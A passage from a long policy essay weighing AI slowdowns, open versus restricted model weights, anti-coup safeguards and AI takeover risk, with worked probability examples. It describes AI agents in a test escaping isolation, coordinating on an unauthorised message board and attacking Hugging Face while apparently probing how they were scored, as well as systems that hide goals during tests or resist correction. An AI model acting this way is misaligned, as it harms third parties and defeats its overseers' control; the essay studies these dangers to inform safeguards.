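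where Δ*R* is the reduction in the risk of abuse, *K* the number of deaths the abuse would cause, *D* the length of the delay in years, and *B* the number of deaths that each year of delay would cause. Suppose that everyone slows for one year, that the risk falls by 4.75 percentage points as in the model, and that the delay costs a million lives. Slowing then saves lives if the abuse would kill more than about 21 million people. If only the careful developer slows and its chance of leading falls to 0.65, the risk falls by less than 1 point, and the abuse would have to kill more than about 114 million. If that chance falls to 0.5, slowing alone costs lives however deadly the abuse would be, because the risk goes up.

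This counts only deaths. Delay would look worse if growth and comfort were also counted, and better if a long tyranny that kills few people were counted.

What people lose from a slowdown also depends on what it restricts. Doctors and scientists can keep using existing models while the development of stronger ones is paused. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company reduces the share of its computing power used to make AI more capable from 64 per cent to 19, and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 per cent to 51. Patients could then benefit from today's AI sooner, but they would wait longer for discoveries that require a stronger model.

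New medicines also have to get through trials. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that process unless regulators change their methods. If promising drugs are already waiting to get through it, a short pause in AI development would delay fewer treatments than one might expect. Faster trials might even more than make up for the delay.

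Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, goes further and suggests that slowing down may make AI development faster overall: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." A disaster could lead to a ban far longer than any pause companies have proposed. But this argument supports a slowdown only if the slowdown would prevent a disaster.

### When officials control the brake

If companies can't slow down on their own, a government has to make them, and heads of government are among the people whom supporters of the argument fear most. An official who can block a model can also threaten to block it unless the company drops its restrictions on military use or makes its chatbot more favorable to the president. Judge Lin's finding that officials used national security powers to punish Anthropic for its criticism supports this worry.

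Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only because of four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the others. He wants protection against political favouritism, and in his November essay he asks for a clear administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland also supports giving the government this power, but he thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because nobody can yet measure a model's risk well enough.

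The AI Futures Project compares two kinds of rule for slowing AI development. One limits the share of computing power that every company may spend on making AI more capable. Because the limit is the same for all, an official can't use it to single out a company he dislikes. If he takes a bribe to ignore a violation, investigators can compare the company's computing figures with the limit. The other rule lets assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is and restrict the riskiest. It could prevent more harm per month of delay because it targets the most dangerous work. But a biased assessor could restrict an opponent's company by claiming its work was dangerous, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

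The blunt rule is safer against power-seeking officials. It is also easier for courts to enforce, because a judge can compare two numbers more easily than two theories of risk.

Either rule could miss the most dangerous developer if it covered only companies. A government that slowed private research but exempted its armed forces would gradually acquire the strongest AI in the country, and nobody outside the government could match or check it. The delay would then give the head of state the lead that, according to the race objection, would go to a foreign rival. A legislature could reduce this danger by applying the same limit to government projects and letting courts and outside auditors inspect them, but a president who wanted the exemption would probably say that national security required it.

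## Whether restricting access puts power in fewer hands

A limit on AI development that exempted the armed forces would leave a head of state with AI that nobody else could match. Restricting access can also concentrate power, even if nobody intends it. When a company withholds a dangerous model, terrorists and criminals can't use it, but neither can people who might need it to resist the company or its government. If the company publishes the model's weights, both groups can use it. Anyone who fears both outside attackers and the people who control AI therefore has reasons both to restrict access and to widen it.

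### One holder or ten

If 4 per cent of controllers are strongly manipulative, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one of ten is, compared with 4 per cent for a single controller. But unlike a sole controller, a dangerous person among the ten would face nine others with the same technology.

Let *p* be the chance that any one holder is dangerous. Let *w*₁ be the chance that a dangerous person who holds the technology alone succeeds in causing a disaster, and *w*ₙ the chance that a dangerous person succeeds against *n* − 1 other holders. The risk is *p* × *w*₁ with one holder and, as long as it is small, about *n* × *p* × *w*ₙ with *n* holders. Spreading the technology is therefore safer if

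*w*ₙ < *w*₁ / *n*

The share of dangerous people cancels out of the comparison. Ten holders are safer than one only if opposition from the others cuts a dangerous person's chance of success to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The table uses invented chances of success and a *p* of 4 per cent.

| Who holds the technology | Chance that a dangerous holder succeeds | Chance of disaster |
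|---|---|---|
| One holder | 50% | 2% |
| Ten holders who can do little to stop each other | 50% | 18% |
| Ten holders who can nearly always stop each other | 2% | 0.8% |

How well the holders of a technology can stop each other from misusing it depends on whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. If ten laboratories can make a deadly germ and one releases it, the other nine can't undo the release. With software flaws, by contrast, the first company to find one can have it fixed for everyone. A coup is probably closer to the software case, because a rival company or a legislature with equally good AI would have a better chance of noticing what the plotters were doing.

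The condition gets harder to meet as the number of holders grows. With a million holders, each dangerous person's chance of success would have to be less than a millionth of a sole holder's. Most people have little money and few computers, so their chances are already low. Even so, a good argument for letting ten governments or companies have a technology may not be a good argument for giving it to everyone.

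The formula also treats all disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be far worse than any single attack should accept a higher risk of attacks to avoid it.

### The case for openness

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) uses the fear of power-seeking people as an argument against restriction. Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer will never be used to send a blackmail threat. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is to offer people a limited service instead of direct access to the model. The few who have full access can retrain the model, study it and use it to build better ones,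 so their advantage grows.

If access is restricted, Howard expects some people who crave power to steal the weights through bribery, blackmail or hacking, since a model is only a set of numbers that anyone can copy. Others would seek powerful positions at the companies that hold the models or in the government departments that regulate them. Restriction would then keep the best AI from ordinary people but not from rich or ruthless ones.

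The studies of students in India and Denmark lend this some support, since dishonest students seemed to prefer careers where dishonesty paid. The attraction of such people to positions of sole control also changes the calculation. Suppose it makes a sole controller three times as likely to be dangerous as each of ten holders. Ten holders are then safer if opposition reduces a dangerous person's chance of success to less than three-tenths, which is much easier to achieve than the one-tenth required without this attraction. However, nobody has measured how strongly such positions attract power-seekers, and Howard relies on history and general reasoning.

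Howard would rather see powerful models published, because he expects most people to use them "to create, and to protect". Publishing works well where each defender's efforts help everyone, as when thousands of programmers look for flaws in the same software, but badly where a single attacker can do serious harm. He would also regulate how people use AI rather than how they develop it, and require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. But a company head who secretly used an unreleased model to gain power would be unlikely to disclose it.

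The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a less dramatic view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject "nonproliferation", or policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. They think such policies will become impossible to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also warn that a flaw in one dominant AI model could expose every product built on it, just as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

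Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They acknowledge that a superintelligent system could be harder to control if AI were widely available. They advise promoting openness cautiously and being ready to change course.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds historical examples. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. It eventually relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Free programs have for years searched for software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems. But not every change went smoothly. When computer worms were new, 15-year-olds could bring down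 major shopping sites.

These examples support openness in computer security, where a defender can repair a flaw before an attacker uses it. They say little about germs.

### The Open Weights letter

In July 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft led a coalition urging policymakers to promote open-weight models, according to Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). The coalition's letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them leaves a few suppliers in control of critical technology.

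Many of the letter's signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Start-ups on the list could build products on free models instead of paying for closed ones. The signatories also ask the government to expand start-ups' access to computing power. Google and OpenAI signed even though their best models are closed, while Anthropic is not on the list. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open weights.

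Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that a few companies, all of them signatories, would still dominate advanced chips and cloud computing. Publishing model weights therefore spreads power over the models more widely, but it may also enrich the companies that control the computing.

The signatories' interests don't make their argument wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor made much the same case a year earlier without a financial interest in selling chips, although Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, one of the signatories.

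### Weights that nobody can recall

The main argument for restricting access is that a developer can't take back a published model. The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Truthout adds that skilled users can remove a model's refusals, or insert hidden backdoors and pass on the altered copy. A company that offers a model as a service can close a customer's account, tighten the filters or repair a flaw, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer.

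Permanence matters because nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model can do. A company that withholds a model can publish it later if it turns out to be harmless, and people will have lost only the benefits of having it sooner. But the company can't take back a published model that turns out to help novices make a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course therefore works only for unpublished models.

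Howard replies that concentrated power is also very hard to reverse. He is right to worry about a long monopoly, but a restriction that lasts a few months gives the people it benefits much less time to secure their position.

Publishing a model's weights also lets any researcher search its internal workings for secret loyalties. But the auditors who found the hidden goal in Marks and colleagues' experiment also had the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out. A company could give several independent auditors both the weights and the data without publishing either. That would help expose a secret loyalty without giving attackers the model, but a chief executive with something to hide would refuse unless the law required it.

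### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the best-documented example of restricted access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. Anthropic kept the model from the public and in April gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could fix their software first. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

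In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing a Financial Times report, lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Samsung and the payments network Swift among the new recipients.

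Anthropic set the conditions for access and chose who received it, though it worked with the US government and others on the expansion. Canada's national cybersecurity agency got access, but BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* observes that this left Canada reliant on the will of an American company. Some critics called the limits a marketing ploy, and Anthropic had filed to go public the day before the June expansion. But the flaws were real, and a precaution can be sensible even if the company taking it profits. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

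The US government then showed that it could overrule the company. The executive branch used a single export control directive to suspend everyone's access to Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards that Anthropic had developed for wider release. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

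Anthropic has since made access less dependent on invitation. In October it introduced three levels of access to advanced hacking abilities. Security teams can apply for these, but Anthropic still judges the applications.

The later models also offer a test of Howard's claim that people with only a restricted service will be far weaker than those with full access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit its help with hacking and biology. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. The safeguards therefore seem to make little difference to ordinary work, and matter mainly where the model could be dangerous. But customers don't get the weights of either version, so only Anthropic can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. Howard's concern about full access applies to the company more than to its vetted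 customers.

### How long a restriction can matter

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests, and the lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest.

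If a four-month lag applied to hacking, attackers could have had an open model as capable as Mythos Preview by early August 2026. An eight-month lag would have given defenders until early December. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

A US ban on open-weight models would not lengthen the lag much if other countries kept publishing them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries.

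A few months can be very useful in computer security because companies can send out repairs quickly. But Anthropic says the slow part is now checking and reporting flaws and repairing the software, not finding the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts such as Glasswing "important but insufficient", because schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the staff to defend themselves. They benefit from a repair to widely used software only if somebody installs it.

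A few months of restricted access help much less in biology, because developing vaccines takes much longer than repairing software. Restricting the model is therefore least adequate where attackers have the greatest advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend controlling what an attacker needs after getting advice from AI, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. AI models have no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in a nuclear bomb, but biological weapons require physical materials.

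The same head start also benefits controllers. A company that restricts each new model until open ones catch up keeps defenders a few months ahead of attackers, but also keeps itself a few months ahead of everyone else. While progress is gradual, that lead gives a would-be dictator only a small advantage. But if AI began to automate AI research and progress accelerated as sharply as Davidson thinks possible, a four-month lead could amount to years of progress. Restriction would then protect people better against outside attackers but expose them to much more danger from controllers.

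### Giving defenders a head start

One compromise, modelled on Glasswing, is to give defenders a dangerous model first and everyone else access later. It is hard to decide how far to widen the first group. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the model or letting a thief use it. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is then 0.2 per cent with 200 users and about 95 per cent with 300,000.

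Such an incident would still usually be less serious than publishing the weights, because Anthropic monitors how customers use its Mythos models and can cut them off. The restriction should also end once an open-weight model can do the same things, because withholding the closed model would then no longer keep the ability from attackers and would mainly handicap defenders still waiting for approval. A rule ending the restriction at that point would also make it harder for a company to prolong a temporary precaution for its own advantage.

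In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed easing the conflict in a different way, by speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. These make wide access to AI safer because they reduce a dangerous person's chance of success no matter who else has AI. Unlike Bostrom's surveillance system, cleaner indoor air does not give a ruler a way to act against opponents.

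Some technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. For example, a model that finds software flaws is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them. Protective equipment can also take years to install, and it would not stop a president who ignored the courts.

In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin suggested an emergency brake in case milder measures failed. Powerful AI chips would keep working only if international bodies renewed permission every week, and the permission would cover either every chip or none. Officials could use the brake to stop AI development, but not to stop only their rivals.

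### Access for several branches of government

If the legislature and courts had AI as good as the president's, they could check whether military systems contained hidden instructions, or whether an official forecast of economic collapse was honest. Sharing access among three branches adds far fewer potential attackers than publishing the model's weights. The branches also have a duty to restrain one another, so they are more likely to resist an abuse than three randomly chosen holders. The branches would offer much less protection if the president's allies controlled all three.

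The public bodies that Mint and BetaKit name as recipients of Mythos Preview are a military alliance and two cybersecurity agencies. They can protect a country's computers from outside attackers, but none of them exists to restrain a head of government. If a legislature or a court had been using Mythos 5, the export control directive would have cut off its access too. A law giving those branches their own access would therefore also have to prevent the president from suspending that access.

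## Whether the concern should aim at institutions or at AI itself

Some of those who call the case for caution misdirected would constrain the people who control AI without slowing its development. For example, a law could stop a president from suspending the courts' access to AI. Others think that AI systems with goals of their own are a greater danger than ambitious people.

Constraints on whoever controls AI can replace caution about advancing it only if they would survive a controller who wants to remove them and are ready before AI can help anyone seize power.

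### Screening leaders for dark traits

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of dark traits that candidates can't easily cheat, for use on future heads of government and chief executives. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, private investigators could look into his past, and brain scans might one day show whether he enjoys seeing others in pain. Each method has a weakness. A charming candidate may have fooled or bribed his colleagues. Researchers would probably have to develop the scans on diagnosed psychopaths, who differ from those clever enough to avoid a diagnosis.

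A test could be useful even if many people already suspect a candidate. Althaus and Baumann point out that many people suspected Hitler, Stalin and Mao, but accusing them was dangerous, and without objective evidence others could dismiss the accusation as slander. If the public trusted the test, everyone would know the result and know that everyone else knew it.

Even a good test would misclassify many people. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 candidates are strongly manipulative and that the test classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 36 of the 40, but also 96 of the other 960, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags are not strongly manipulative. However, only 4 of the 868 who pass are strongly manipulative, or about 0.5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent of all candidates. A test can therefore be unfair to many candidates and still protect the public well. It protects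 the public much less if manipulative people learn to beat it. If it catches only 12 of the 40, about 3 per cent of those who pass are strongly manipulative.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that governments might falsely label their opponents psychopaths. A ruler who controlled the examiners could use the test to keep rivals out. Voters might also ignore a bad result, since some seem to like ruthless leaders. A founder who owns his company could refuse to take the test.

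Screening is more practical for leaders who are appointed, for example when a board chooses a chief executive or a defence ministry chooses the head of an AI project. Althaus and Baumann compare it to a top-secret security clearance, which can involve interviews with former spouses, a review of psychiatric records and sometimes a polygraph. Such checks could begin now, but reliable brain tests would take years of research, so that part of the proposal would benefit most from slower AI development.

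### AI systems that refuse to help

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone stage a coup. Developers would put these rules in a model spec, a document they use in training that describes how a model should behave. Robot soldiers that reliably refused illegal orders would restore the check that human soldiers provide today.

Such rules are hard to write well. In a constitutional crisis, two officials may each claim that the law is on their side, and the AI system would have to decide whom to believe. Some preparations for a coup may also be legal, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, and the rules would have to forbid that separately. Others look like ordinary politics. A single request for help with lobbying is innocent, and a plot might become visible only over many conversations. Forethought therefore wants companies to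 keep, and later review, records of how people use their systems. It also wants the systems to alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup.

Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule for weapons, that fully autonomous ones should never fire on their own country's citizens. Under this rule, only human soldiers could respond to a rebellion. A robot could follow the rule without interpreting the constitution, though it would still have to tell citizens from foreign invaders.

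Anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. Engineers often retrain models for research, and a company may keep versions that refuse nothing. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use such versions, or not making them at all. Requiring permission would not stop a chief executive who could overrule those people.

A president can't retrain a supplier's model himself, and Forethought notes that governments can't change a supplier's terms of service on their own. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests these limits offer weak protection, because the department could blacklist the company and buy from others. Refusals built into AI systems would restrain a president only if every supplier included them, which would probably require a law.

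Such a law could pass before the technology is ready, but the robots would have to refuse illegal orders reliably. People can still trick AI models into breaking their rules, and a robot army would offer little protection if clever phrasing could get it to obey illegal orders. Testers would need time to try the robots in a great many situations before an army bought them.

### Audits for secret loyalties

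A model could help one person and refuse everyone else. To catch this, Forethought proposes giving auditors access to the model's internal workings, its training data, the code used to train it, and the record of changes to that code. Building in such a loyalty might require unusual techniques that leave traces in the code.

Companies can also make tampering harder by dividing the work among separate teams. They could calculate a digital fingerprint from a model's weights as soon as training ends and store copies of it in several places. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone later changed the weights, but it would not reveal a loyalty built in during training. Forethought recommends testing all these defences by having a team try to insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions.

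A chief executive could cancel the audits, but customers who required an audit before buying would notice. An army that refused to buy unaudited systems would therefore have power over a company head, but not over a president, who wouldn't need the systems' loyalty to be secret. Whether audits work also depends on the pace of development, because outsiders may be unable to check a company that gets far ahead.

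### Several suppliers and several commanders

Forethought also wants armed forces to develop their AI with the help of several independent companies. Using more companies makes it less likely that all of them are corrupt, but more likely that at least one is. Suppose each of three companies has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that all three are corrupt is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single supplier.

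Davidson thinks a tenth of an army's machines might be enough for a coup, so if each company supplied a third of them, one corrupt company could be enough. Buying from several companies is safer only if the honest companies' systems would detect or resist the corrupt ones. It is therefore better to have several companies' AI check every weapon than to give each company its own share of the army.

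A president who lawfully commands all the armed machines can use them regardless of who built them. Forethought describes two ways to divide that command. In the first, each officer directs a small group of machines, so a general needs many officers to cooperate before using a large force. In the second, a large force can act only after several people approve the order, and a court might also be able to veto it.

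These rules govern who gives orders, so legislators could adopt them before armies have robots to command, though passing them would take political time. A determined president could still get around them by replacing the officers one by one, or by claiming in an emergency that shared approval was too slow, but others would be able to see him doing it.

### Evaluators, the White House accord and audit laws

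Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A visiting auditor mostly sees what the company chooses to show. Someone who works there every day has a better chance of noticing an unreleased model that only the chief executive uses. But a company that accepts evaluators voluntarily can send them away, so those who want to stay may hesitate to criticise it.

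On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking the accord, and it does not restrain the president.

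A commenter on Forethought's report warns that leaders might respond to the danger of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of supervising AI companies. Hadshar also warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Auditors who answer to a legislature or a court as well as the president would reduce this problem.

A law that requires audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, is more durable than a company's promise because a chief executive can't cancel it. But its value depends on how much access it gives auditors, and a state has little power over a president. A federal law could cover both companies and government projects, though it would probably take longer to pass.

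### Whether removable safeguards are worth having

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, partly because many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would not work for years to create one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten out of 100 leaders would seize power with a robot army that already obeyed them, but only two would first dismantle the rules against such an army. Removable rules would then prevent eight of the ten coups. The rules would do least against the most determined leaders, who may also be the most dangerous.

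Other powerful people also have a reason to defend the safeguards, since nearly all of them would lose if someone else seized power. The safeguards will be easier to defend if they impose little burden, because an executive has a good excuse to abolish a security rule that slows every engineer.

Constraining those who control AI is therefore a more direct remedy than slowing development, but the pace of development still matters. Forethought says that all of these measures have to be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. If they won't be, those who would rely on them have a reason to want more time.

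### How AI takeover differs from a coup

80,000 Hours, which published Hadshar's profile, rates AI takeover as the world's most pressing problem and extreme power concentration as one of the most pressing. The two dangers develop through similar steps.

| Step | Coup by people | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes powerful enough | It surpasses human experts at hacking, strategy and designing weapons | The same |
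| Someone or something wants power | A leader wants control | Training leaves an AI system with goals that nobody intended |
| The aim stays hidden | The leader conceals a loyalty or disguises his purpose | The system behaves well during tests |
| AI gets into important institutions | Companies and armed forces deploy systems that obey the leader | They deploy systems that only appear to obey |
| Power changes hands | The systems act for the leader | The systems act for themselves |

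The risks of an AI takeover and a human-led coup differ mainly in how alignment affects them. Alignment would prevent an AI takeover but give a coup leader a more reliable tool. Forethought notes that if alignment fails, a coup leader's AI systems might pretend to be loyal and later take power for themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A coup needs a person with bad intentions, but an AI system can break its limits even when nobody has them. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's investigation, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

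METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, which is very different from trying to rule a country. Breaking into computers was also the kind of work OpenAI had given them. They went wrong in which target they chose and in working together.

The incident is still good evidence against the view that AI is dangerous only in the wrong hands. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that their operator had not authorised. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Screening OpenAI's executives for dark traits would not have prevented the attack. Better isolation and closer monitoring of the agents might have, and both would also make it harder for an executive to misuse them in secret.

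### How experts rank the two dangers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

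Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or human rights. The experts answered once assuming that nobody would take extra precautions, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

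| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm without extra precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth for average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks that each scored 3.49. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

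The study supports taking power concentration seriously, but it can't settle whether coups or AI takeover are more dangerous. The uncertainty range for power centralisation runs from 12 to 25 per cent, so its small lead over misalignment means little. The study's categories also don't match these two dangers. "Power centralisation" included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high score without expecting anyone to seize a state. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", could cover harm caused by either people or AI.

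Saeri and colleagues add that experts on a risk tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and nearly four-fifths of the whole panel came from Europe or North America. The researchers also didn't ask which precautions would work.

The experts gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. This is awkward in the case of power centralisation, because developers and governments are also the most able to benefit from it.

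### Whether a human ruler would be worse

The choice of target also depends on how bad each outcome would be. In the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that rule by AI would be less bad than rule by a person who used AI to take over the world.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI system. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often does too. Developers reward AI models for being honest, patient and kind, and can watch them much more closely than a society watches its members. He therefore expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than people do.

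But the average person doesn't take over the world, and the average AI system might not either. Suppose we score how well someone would use total power, and people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose AI systems average 1, but with a standard deviation of 2 because nobody knows what values future systems will have. If only those scoring below −1.5 would seize power, the people who seized it would average about −1.9 and the AI systems that did would average about −2.5. So even if AI systems would use power better than people on average, the ones that seized it could use it worse than the people who would.

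Davidson thinks this picture overstates the case against AI. In his view, whether an AI system seizes power depends less on what it ultimately values than on whether it respects laws and accepts human correction. A takeover would show that developers had failed to teach it to accept correction, but they might still have given it fairly good values. A person who seized the world would probably have strong dark traits and might torture people out of sadism or revenge. Davidson considers this less likely in an AI system. He also expects that an AI system capable of taking over would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the human could take advice from AI.

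The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on how well present models behave. Davidson concedes that developers may train future systems mainly on automated tasks, rewarding them for finishing the work and using resources well. Such systems might fill the future with something that has almost no value to people. A model that behaves kindly while developers can correct it may behave differently once they can't. Most tyrants would at least want some people to survive, but an AI system with strange goals might not.

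A commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that various forum members had considered which would be worse and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. Nobody has evidence of how either a human or an AI would rule the world, so people on both sides are comparing two unknowns.

### When preventing one danger increases the other

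A commenter on Forethought's report argues that preventing coups could do harm. If a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and would end the race that makes AI takeover likely, a coup would reduce the expected harm whenever the chance of AI takeover would otherwise be more than 10 per cent.

Finnveden, who co-wrote the report, replies that successful coups would mostly happen where AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Most people would oppose a coup leader, so he couldn't easily use them to watch his AI systems and would have to trust the systems. If the systems could take over a country and still handed it to him, alignment was probably working.

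Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that AI takeover has a 20 per cent chance overall but only 5 per cent in the cases where a coup would succeed, and that an AI takeover would cause 100 units of harm and a human takeover 10. In those cases, preventing the coup replaces 10 units of harm with an expected 5. If the chance of AI takeover were 20 per cent in those cases too, preventing the coup would replace 10 units with an expected 20.

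Another participant doubts that AI takeover would be much less likely after a coup, because the race with other countries could continue. AI systems with their own goals might also keep a human ruler in place while he was useful to them. Attempting a coup could also be dangerous, since a plotter would have to teach AI systems to deceive auditors and rush the systems into the army.

Finnveden accepts that some measures against coups could raise the risk of AI takeover. Let *x* be the amount by which a measure lowers the chance of a human takeover, *y* the amount by which it raises the chance of an AI takeover, and *h* the harm of a human takeover as a fraction of the harm of an AI takeover. The measure reduces expected harm if

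*x* × *h* > *y*

If *h* is 0.1, a measure that makes human takeover 5 percentage points less likely is worth having only if it makes AI takeover less than half a point more likely. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the measure is worth having even if it makes AI takeover almost 5 points more likely. Davidson's comparison therefore matters most for measures that reduce one danger while increasing the other.

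One such measure is keeping several AI projects instead of merging them. Separate projects can check one another, but competition may lead them to neglect safety. A single project would face less of that pressure and could spend more on protecting its models from theft.

Training AI systems to refuse orders can create a similar conflict. A system that decides which orders are legitimate may also resist people trying to correct its mistakes. One commenter warns that if developers gave a system the wrong values and it defended those values, nobody could undo the mistake. A system with a narrower design would refuse to help seize power but would still let people retrain it or switch it off. The danger would then come from whoever controls the retraining, so several people should have to approve it.

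### Measures against both dangers

Most measures don't involve such a trade-off. Participants in the same discussion list several that would work against both dangers.

| Measure | How it hinders a coup | How it hinders AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden goals | They can expose a loyalty to one person | They can expose goals the system developed by accident |
| Security around training and model weights | It stops insiders from altering a model | It stops an AI system from passing its goals to its successors |
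| Monitoring of AI use inside companies | It reveals an executive's secret projects | It reveals agents that exceed their instructions |
| Disclosure of capabilities and large uses of computing power | Rivals and legislators learn who is gaining an advantage | Outsiders learn when a system has become dangerous |
| Clear limits on AI in government and the armed forces | A leader has less room to misuse it | An AI system has less room to gain power |

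People who disagree about which danger is greater can therefore support the same measures. Extra time would be most valuable for these measures, because a year spent improving audits, for example, would reduce both dangers.

The table leaves one gap. Audits, security and monitoring inside companies mainly expose hidden activity, so they would do little against a president who openly demands obedience from a robot army. Only limits on what the army may do, and on how many of its machines one person may command, would restrain him. Researchers who worry mainly about AI takeover have less reason to work on dividing command among human officers, so that work needs support from people who worry about power-seeking rulers.
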